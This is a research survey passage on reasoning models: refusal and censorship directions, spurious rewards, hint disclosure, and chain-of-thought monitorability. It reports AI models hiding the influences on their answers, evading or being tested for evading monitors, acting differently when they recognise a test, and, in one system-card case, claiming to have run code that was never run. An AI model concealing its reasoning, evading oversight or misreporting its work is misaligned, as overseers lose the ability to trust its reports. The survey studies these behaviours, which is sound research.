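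The steering result has held up only in part. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering with a harm direction reversed 33% of such judgments in the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an initial effect disappeared in a stricter test that matched the steering strength and included a random direction.

The same study found that in gpt-oss-20b, the separation between harm and refusal depends on where it is measured. A harm direction taken from the end of the request had a similarity of 0.16 to a refusal direction taken later. The similarity was 0.49 when both directions came from the chain of thought and 0.98 when both came from the end of the request, where the examples used to compute them largely overlapped. Reblitz-Richardson did not test by intervention whether refusal in this model relies on the harm signal.

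A behavioural test suggests that gpt-oss-20b's decision whether to refuse can still change during its reasoning. When its chain of thought began with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. The opposite argument changed six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. The samples are tiny, but the result fits the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw. It is also notable because the model did not write the added arguments, and Macar and colleagues found that inserted text of this kind usually has little effect on the final outcome. Activity along the refusal direction also shifted, but random directions shifted as far about one time in five, so this adds little evidence.

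Reblitz-Richardson traced how such directions develop during training in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. Directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining. Supervised training rotated them by about 40 degrees, and neither preference training nor reinforcement learning moved them noticeably after that. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of 0.16 to the corresponding direction in the base model. That is about twice what a matched comparison would give by chance, but far below the 0.74 that Ward and colleagues found for backtracking in another pair of models. Training after pretraining may therefore build refusal more than it builds backtracking, so findings about one behaviour may not hold for the other.

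Reinforcement learning can also lead models to answer requests that they recognise as harmful. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used rewards for misbehaviour to train gpt-oss-20b and several models that had earlier been trained to have a particular character. After 120 steps, about 86% of the character-trained models' seriously harmful answers followed reasoning that called the request harmful or questioned whether to answer it, compared with 24% for gpt-oss-20b. In most of these cases, the character-trained models then interpreted the rule against harmful answers so narrowly that it didn't cover the request. These figures come from the text of the reasoning, not from activations. They suggest that a monitor reading this text could still spot signs of misbehaviour in the character-trained models, but much less often in gpt-oss-20b.

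### Political censorship in DeepSeek and Qwen models

Chinese models also refuse or deflect questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, sometimes without reasoning at all. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On most of the sensitive prompts, the models produced an empty chain of thought, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression".

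| Model | Prompts | Refusal phrases in the answer | Empty chain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5B | Politically sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 7B | Politically sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 32B | Politically sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

Nearly every refusal of a sensitive prompt came with an empty chain of thought. In another 33% to 44% of cases, the chain was empty but the answer contained no refusal phrase, and these answers often repeated the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans infer that the developer gave political subjects priority over safety. The refusal rates are weak evidence for this, since some of the sensitive prompts were selected because an earlier Qwen model had refused them. The empty chains are better evidence of special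 treatment, because they almost never occurred on harmful or harmless prompts.

The first token after the marker that opens the chain of thought shows whether the model is about to reason. Cyberey and Evans used this token's probabilities to score each prompt from −1 (certain reasoning) to 1 (certain suppression). They weighted the 7-billion-parameter model's activations by these scores to compute a direction. Steering along it made empty chains more likely, and steering against it made them less likely. With suppression reduced, the model explained why the events at Tiananmen Square are a taboo subject, so it already had that knowledge. On Taiwan, its answer moved from the government's position to acknowledging the dispute, and at a higher strength to calling Taiwan an independent nation. The direction may therefore carry political content as well as controlling whether the model reasons,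 and the answer at any one strength can't be treated as the model's "real" view.

An empty chain of thought accompanies refusal but does little to cause it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found empty chains in 96% of refusals by DeepSeek-R1-70B, apparently the distilled Llama model of that size. When the researchers forced an empty chain on 100 harmless queries, the model refused only three. Something the model detects in the prompt probably causes both the empty chain and the refusal. In the full DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, censorship can also come after the reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that for nearly all of the 99 most frequently censored topics in its data, the chain contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did.

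Detecting a sensitive subject and acting on it are separate steps. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reports that probes recognised politically sensitive questions perfectly in four models, but the same kind of probe also distinguished food from technology perfectly. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes a stricter test, on a category of political question left out of the probe's training. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 100%, while probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance. The models' responses nevertheless differed widely. GLM-4-9B refused only 12% of the time, although its activations clearly distinguished sensitive questions from matched ones. When Frank ablated the direction for political sensitivity, most of the models answered accurately, but one made up historical events, apparently because its direction was entangled with the facts themselves.

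Researchers have also found censorship without starting from a list of sensitive topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on two models at once. They set aside one group of features for each model and a third for both to share. The reserved features can help reconstruct only their own model's activations, so they tend to capture what the other model lacks. They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, in another run, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-20b. Both Qwen-based models, which are distilled, had features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with these features switched censorship on and off. The Llama model had a feature for American exceptionalism, and gpt-oss-20b had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

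In tests with artificial data, this method found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives, so the steering results are stronger evidence than a feature's place in the reserved group. The study also can't establish whether DeepSeek or Qwen introduced the political feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, because that model combines a Qwen3 model with reasoning from DeepSeek. Some of the sensitivity seems to predate reasoning training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 base model to match the activations of its chat version on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects, but the two models still differed sharply on China-sensitive ones.

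This kind of steering also works on larger reasoning models. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking declined to answer a question about what young Chinese people think of their political system, but gave a balanced answer when steered. The answer was not hostile to China, which suggests that this direction affects whether the model answers more than what opinion it expresses.

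### Awareness of being tested

Researchers measure refusal rates on test prompts, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links awareness of being tested to refusal and reports that the kind of test matters, since framing a prompt as a capabilities test predicts compliance.

Researchers can use the difference-of-means recipe to look for a test-awareness direction, comparing prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like real use. Steering along it would show how far a model's refusals depend on test awareness. The two sets of prompts would be hard to match, because requests in safety test sets tend to be short and blunt. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model comparisons to track evaluation-aware behaviour while training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. For open models, the blackmail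 scenario in *Thought Branches* would be a natural place to try such a direction, because its fictional company and convenient deadline could easily mark it as a test.

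## Whether findings repeat across model families

A finding about R1-Distill-Qwen-14B may hold for reasoning models in general, only for models that Qwen pretrained, or only for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Testing a larger model from the same family can't separate these possibilities. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a different base model but the same teacher. An independent test needs a different base model and, if the new model is also distilled, a different teacher.

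There are far fewer independent tests than models. Venhoff and colleagues' reconstruction of the reasoning gain covers nine pairs of models, eight of which start from Qwen2.5. The ninth starts from Llama, but its reasoning model was distilled from R1. The four models trained by reinforcement learning alone all come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, so they count as one test at four sizes. Models with different names can also be related. The flagship Qwen3 models were first trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, which started from Qwen2.5-32B.

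The table shows which reasoning models researchers used to test the main findings. The second column includes models that had imitation training before reinforcement learning.

| Finding | Trained with reinforcement learning | Distilled | Tested in independent families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering along a direction starts or stops backtracking | QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think | R1-Distill (Qwen and Llama) | Yes, Qwen and Olmo |
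| A few attention heads check the answer | Qwen2.5-3B trained on Countdown | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with weaker results | No; related heads in Llama and Phi chat models |
| Plans and doubts change the answer more than calculations | None | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No, one teacher |
| Probes can read the final answer early on easy questions | DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b | R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen3-8B | Yes, DeepSeek and gpt-oss |
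| Most stored weights stay the same | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, several Qwen models | Does not apply | Yes; also Llama and Gemma chat models, over single steps |
| Small additions rebuild most of the gain | Open-Reasoner-Zero, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mostly low recovery in R1-Distill | Partly, Qwen and Llama |
| Ablating a direction reduces refusals | gpt-oss-20b | R1-Distill (Qwen and Llama), Qwen3-8B | Yes, but chat models give mixed results |

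Researchers have tested the findings on early answers, sparse updates and steered backtracking across model families, but often not the narrower versions of those findings. For example, Ward and colleagues showed that a vector from a base model can make the trained model backtrack, but they tested only one Llama pair. Nobody seems to have looked for the verification heads in a reasoning model outside the Qwen family, or ranked sentences by importance in a model with a teacher other than R1. The table omits Mistral, Kimi and GLM reasoning models because there appear to be no studies of their activations.

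### Why Llama gained less than Qwen

The reliance on Qwen matters because the same training can affect two families very differently. Gandhi and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if it occurs in some successful attempts, so there are few chances to strengthen backtracking in a model that almost never does it.

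To test this explanation, they first trained Llama to imitate Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. After this priming, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Priming with wrong solutions that displayed the habits worked as well as priming with correct ones. Priming with empty chains of thought, or with placeholder text as long as the real chains, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement. In the model primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

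Priming used the same puzzle as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general method. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, which Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen if the source texts contained the habits, but improved little if they didn't. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets of texts, so its writing style alone can't explain the difference.

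This is good causal evidence that early habits matter, though it comes from one puzzle and one small model per family. It also makes the finding about verification heads harder to generalise, because another team found those heads in the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the same puzzle. Unprimed Llama wrote few checks at any stage of training. It still solved some puzzles, so it may have similar heads that work without written checks, but confirming this would require looking for them.

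### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for a right answer. In one run, a coin flip decided whether each attempt earned 1 or 0. In another, only a particular wrong answer earned a reward. The table shows the gains in percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

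| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| A selected wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. In OLMo2 and Llama 3 models, rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong ones usually had little effect on scores or lowered them.

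Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to "code reasoning", in which a model writes a Python program and, unable to run it, makes up the output. The last column shows the results when they made untrained models begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Effect of the opening (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
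| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | −21.6 |

Training with random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained Python to 95.6%. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 94% of the gain came from problems on which the model stopped writing Python, so two models from one family can improve for opposite reasons. A suitable reward can also help a model from another family. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when any boxed answer earned a reward, but gained 8.9 points when the answer also had to contain no Python.

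A coin flip carries no information about the answer, but GRPO's clipping can still push training in one direction, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show with an example. With ε at 0.2, the limits are 1.2 and 0.8 times a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, so the pushes roughly balance. A token at 0.85 can never cross the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Only the lower limit can affect it, and that limit blocks decreases. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, whatever the reward. (DeepSeek's much looser limit for R1 would nearly remove this effect.)

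When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the main explanation for the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping instead makes the output less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. QwQ is a Qwen model, so only the Llama result is evidence from another family, and it conflicts with most of Shao and colleagues' results.

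Findings may not hold even within a single model family. *Spurious Rewards* treats OLMo-2 as a model that random rewards don't help, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports different outcomes for two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from pretraining and one from the later "mid-training" stage. Both checkpoints learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards, so the difference must come from what each had already learned.

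### Memorised test problems

Some of Qwen's gains may come from memorized test problems. Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

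The researchers then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. They conclude that spurious rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives a similar explanation for Qwen3-8B, which gained from incorrect rewards, unlike Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. However, Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

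Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The random problems are long calculations with decimal answers, so they differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model couldn't do by recalling answers alone. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as explanations and leaves the question open.

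The scores reported for models before RL training are also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without its official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

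These problems affect the reconstruction studies, many of which use Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. That is a recovery of 74%, about the same as Venhoff and colleagues' average for their RL-trained models. High recovery in this setting is therefore weak evidence about what an addition contains. Venhoff and colleagues' random vectors made their hybrids worse, so noise alone doesn't explain their result, but the trained vectors could still have helped the models recall solutions. Results on computer-generated puzzles such as Countdown are less affected by this problem.

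### Behaviour in 15 models

The broadest comparison covers text rather than activations. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from seven families, including Kimi, GLM, OLMo and Nemotron. Seven of the models also take images as input. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 responses, and the researchers calculated each behaviour's "lift":

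lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Text-only models were right in 51.4% of responses that expressed uncertainty and 65.3% of those that didn't, a lift of −13.9 points. The table shows how often four of the behaviours appeared on MATH-500 and their lift across all text-only tests.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
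| Considering alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |

The first three behaviours were more common in reasoning models in all seven families, so the increase is well replicated. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does not favour the behaviours that best predict a right answer. However, the figure for well-matched confidence is suspect because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling. It labelled confidence as well matched in 84.7% of right answers but only 0.6% of wrong ones, although a wrong answer given with appropriately low confidence should also count.

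Lift also mixes the effect of a behaviour with the difficulty of the question. When the researchers compared eight responses by Qwen3-4B-Thinking to each question, uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy, but responses with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without. Self-correction may be more useful than the pooled figure suggests, though responses that were already heading towards the right answer may also have been easier to correct.

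The 15 models had different mixtures of training, and one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had no reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B had been through supervised training but not reinforcement learning. The reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and the chat version in 1.0%, so much of OLMo's self-correction was in place before reinforcement learning began.

### Refusal directions that fail in some families

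Removing a refusal direction can have opposite effects in different chat models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) computed this direction in five models as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, then ablated it in every layer. Only one of the five, the distilled model Qwen3-14B, can reason at length, and they ran it with reasoning turned off.

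| Model | Harmful requests refused | After ablating the direction | After ablating a random direction | Change in predictions on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R 7B | 68% | 33% | 69% | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 47% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 62% | 69% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 94% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 100% | 68% | 11.34 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction with a divergence of 0.1 or more, because removing it would disturb the model too much. Only Command-R's direction falls below that threshold. For Gemma, ablating the full direction produced garbled text, so the 100% comes from a variant that first removed the part of the direction shared with the model's average activation.

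The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Gupta and colleagues used the layer where the two averages were furthest apart, always more than 80% of the way through the network. Four of 21 candidate layers in Qwen3-14B and 11 of 41 in Llama would have passed Arditi and colleagues' test, so another layer might have worked better in those models. No candidate layer passed in Mistral or Gemma. Yamaguchi and colleagues' ablation reduced refusals in Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, so the reversal may not be typical of Qwen3.

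The direction was more consistent as a predictor. Gupta and colleagues also gave the models tools, such as one for wire transfers, and found that low activity along the direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). Researchers still have to test whether ablating a direction has the expected effect in a new family, even if it predicts behaviour well there.

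## Tests run on both open and closed reasoning models

The strongest reasoning models are closed, but outside researchers can give open and closed models the same questions and compare the results. How much they learn depends on what each company's interface returns.

### What an outsider can see

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returns answers to developers with the reasoning left blank. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, they can request a summary written by a different model, but never the raw chain of thought. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. OpenAI also hides the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and reports only how many tokens it used. An earlier OpenAI guide, *Reasoning models*, describes optional summaries for GPT-5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models but does not cover Gemini 4.

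| What an outsider gets | Open model | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Full text | Optional summary | Hidden; optional summary in GPT-5.5 | Optional summary |
| Length of the reasoning | Yes | Only as part of the total output | Yes | Yes |
| A way to turn reasoning off | In some models | No | No | No, at most a minimal setting |
| A restart from a chosen sentence | Yes | No | No | No |
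| Activations and weights | Yes | No | No | No |

Without activations, outsiders can't train probes, steer the model or build sparse autoencoders. Without weights, they can't measure what training changed.

Only part of the resampling test can be run on closed models. *Thought Anchors* restarts a model from a chosen sentence, which requires the raw text and the ability to supply the beginning of the response. Requests to Anthropic's current models fail if they supply this beginning, edit the reasoning, or change the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Forced answering fails for the same reason. A researcher can still delete a sentence from the prompt, collect 100 answers with it and 100 without it, and calculate the same divergence. This shows which part of the question affected the answer, but not which part of the reasoning did.

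AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Outsiders who repeat an old test on a newer Claude may therefore be scoring a summary instead of the full reasoning.

### Whether models admit using a hint

The best-known test on both kinds of model is in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*,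 gives the rates of acknowledgment as 25% for Claude and 39% for R1.

R1 and Claude both usually failed to disclose the hint, though R1, the open model, disclosed it somewhat more often. Differences in size and training might explain the gap, but age can't, because the two models came out within about a month of each other in early 2025. R1 was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has not published Claude's size or described its training in comparable detail.

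Young repeated the test on 12 models and 498 questions, and R1 disclosed the hint in 74.8% of cases. Young suggests three reasons for the increase: the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the R1 served online may have changed. R1's score differed by 36 points between the two versions of the test, more than the original 14-point gap between Claude and R1, so Young's figures for open models are not comparable with the 25% for Claude.

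The table shows six of the 12 models. Young lists reinforcement learning in the training of all of them. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and the second method combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models. The last two columns come from a simple keyword search.

| Model | Disclosed, main judge | Disclosed, second method | Hint mentioned in the chain | Hint mentioned in the answer |
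|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 models by one judging method and first by the other, although Young writes that the ranking is stable across the two. The main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword rules accepted any mention of it. A model that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the keyword rules but might fail the main judge's test.

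The hint may not have caused some of the counted switches, and a chain of thought that omits a hint with no effect is not misleading. Young ran each question once with the hint and once without, and treated any switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. But when one condition added no text and only moved the target answer to first place, models still switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance produced that many switches with every kind of hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches that followed the hint "you chose this answer before". That hint had the lowest disclosure rate, 35.5%, compared with 79.4% for supposedly stolen answers.

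The number of parameters a model uses per token accounted for only 7% of the variation in disclosure, and two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models scored higher in two families, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ahead of R1 and Qwen3.5-27B ahead of QwQ-32B. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the study didn't vary training while holding other factors fixed.

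One of the 12 models, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, may be closed. Young lists it as open but gives its size as undisclosed, and the size would be known if the weights were public. It had the lowest disclosure rate by both methods, but it was also the second weakest of the 12 on questions without hints, so its low rate is little evidence that closed models disclose less.

The last two columns of the table matter most for closed models. A researcher who treated gpt-oss-120b as closed and read only its answers would have found no mention of a hint, although 93% of its chains mentioned one. Young interprets this as the model suppressing what it had noticed. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, and a short answer has no room to explain the choice. Either way, a low disclosure rate in a closed model's answers reveals very little about its reasoning.

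Some results also hold for both open and closed models. Chua and Evans (2025) tested the open models QwQ and R1 and Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on MMLU questions with hints that invite the model to defer to someone's opinion. All three acknowledged the hint's influence much more often than comparable chat models. With open models, researchers can also insert the hint into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that R1 disclosed plausible hints inserted this way 35.3% of the time and extreme ones 5.1%. Outsiders can't run this version on current Claude models because Anthropic rejects edited reasoning.

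### Whether a monitor can follow the reasoning

Hint tests measure whether a model reports an influence on its answer, but a company that monitors its models wants to know whether a reader of the reasoning would notice misbehaviour. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested this by giving models a main task and a secret side task, while a second model acted as monitor. Letting the monitor read the reasoning raised its catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

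Both models are closed, but OpenAI had given METR access to raw reasoning that outsiders don't normally see. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and it thinks this could partly explain the difference. Comparing an open model's full reasoning with a closed model's summary would have the same problem, making the closed model look harder to monitor than it is. METR also found that models able to complete longer tasks were better both at doing the side task unnoticed and at catching other models doing it. An older open model and a newer closed one may therefore score differently just because one is more capable.

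In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The researchers say the method doesn't replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor. A chain of thought can also contain a complete argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way. The early readings of R1's answers on easy questions, described in the section on probes, may be an example.

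Models with high average scores can still write strange passages. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. GPT-5 sometimes writes gibberish in its chain of thought. Reasoning can therefore become hard to read in both open and closed models, though a bilingual reader could follow much of R1-Zero's text. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not favor readable reasoning, which probably explains R1-Zero's language mixing. It is unclear whether this also explains GPT-5's gibberish, because OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained the model.

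The most recent results cover only a closed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

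A model's age therefore has no consistent effect on how much it discloses. The newer open models in Young's study disclosed hints more often, while OpenAI's newer closed model revealed less. The two tests differ so much that both trends could hold in open and closed models alike. The obvious next step is to run OpenAI's evasion tests on successive versions of an open model.

Astra may also differ from open models in its architecture. According to the trade publication Forkast, it uses "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If the report is right, the difference matters when generalising from open models, because a model with recurrent depth could carry out more sequential steps per token than it has layers, so it would have less need to write down intermediate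 results.

### The same output from different mechanisms

Even if an open and a closed model behaved identically on every test above, they might produce that behaviour in different ways. Suppose both solve a Countdown puzzle with a target of 28 and write this (the example is invented):

> 40 / 20 × 14 = 28. Wait, let me check. 28 matches the target, so this works.

In the open model, attention heads compare the result with the target in the prompt, and that comparison determines the verdict. The closed model makes no comparison and writes the remark because it has learned from its training text that such remarks usually follow a finished calculation. The second mechanism is plausible, since Hu, Ward and colleagues traced a "Wait" in a distilled model to features that had little to do with checking.

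The two models write the same text whenever the first result is right. They differ only after a mistake, when the open model rejects a result of 34 and the closed one approves it. If first results are right 98% of the time, 100 puzzles will contain about two cases that can distinguish the mechanisms.

With the open model, a researcher can replace 28 with 34 in the chain of thought and see whether the verdict changes, or switch off the heads and see whether checking fails, without waiting for those cases. With the closed model, they need to collect natural mistakes and hope that the summary preserves the verdict. They could also put a wrong solution in the prompt and ask the model to check it, but the model may treat that solution differently from its own work.

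A difference in behaviour between the two models is more informative than a match. If the closed model regularly approved wrong results that the open model rejected, heads like those that control checking in the open model could not be controlling it in the same way in the closed one.

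## Internal studies of closed models and the case for inferring from open ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published some findings about the internals of their closed models, mostly from safety work. They were usually trying to catch unwanted behaviour, so they give little detail on how the models backtrack or check answers. However, several of the findings have counterparts in open models.

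### Turning Claude's activations into text

Several of Anthropic's findings come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector h into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild the vector:

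h → text → ĥ

Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to bring ĥ close to h. An NLA produces text that people can read directly, whereas someone has to label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) afterwards. The researchers built NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found that the texts became more informative during training.

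Training rewards a text for helping to rebuild the vector, whether or not the text is true. For example, if the text is "a nurse asks for help with a budget" and the second model ignores the word "nurse", training does not penalize a wrong guess about the person's job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an NLA study of Mythos 5.1. The card mentions reinforcement learning environments but doesn't say whether the model also learned to reason by imitation. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some transcripts as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where these transcripts diverged from the NLA texts.

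In one group of cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the NLA texts suggested that it had decided to act before it began reasoning. This resembles the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Their evidence from open models is stronger because they scored their probes against known final answers on hundreds of questions. Anthropic gives neither a count nor an example of these cases, and because it started from transcripts that already looked bad, the study can't show how often this happens.

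The card does include an example of a made-up result. In a chat with no tools for running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA text at those words correctly stated that the model "never actually ran it in the session". This shows that the activations contained information about the fabrication, but not that this information affected what the model wrote. The same limit applies to the correctness probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B.

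### Signs of being tested

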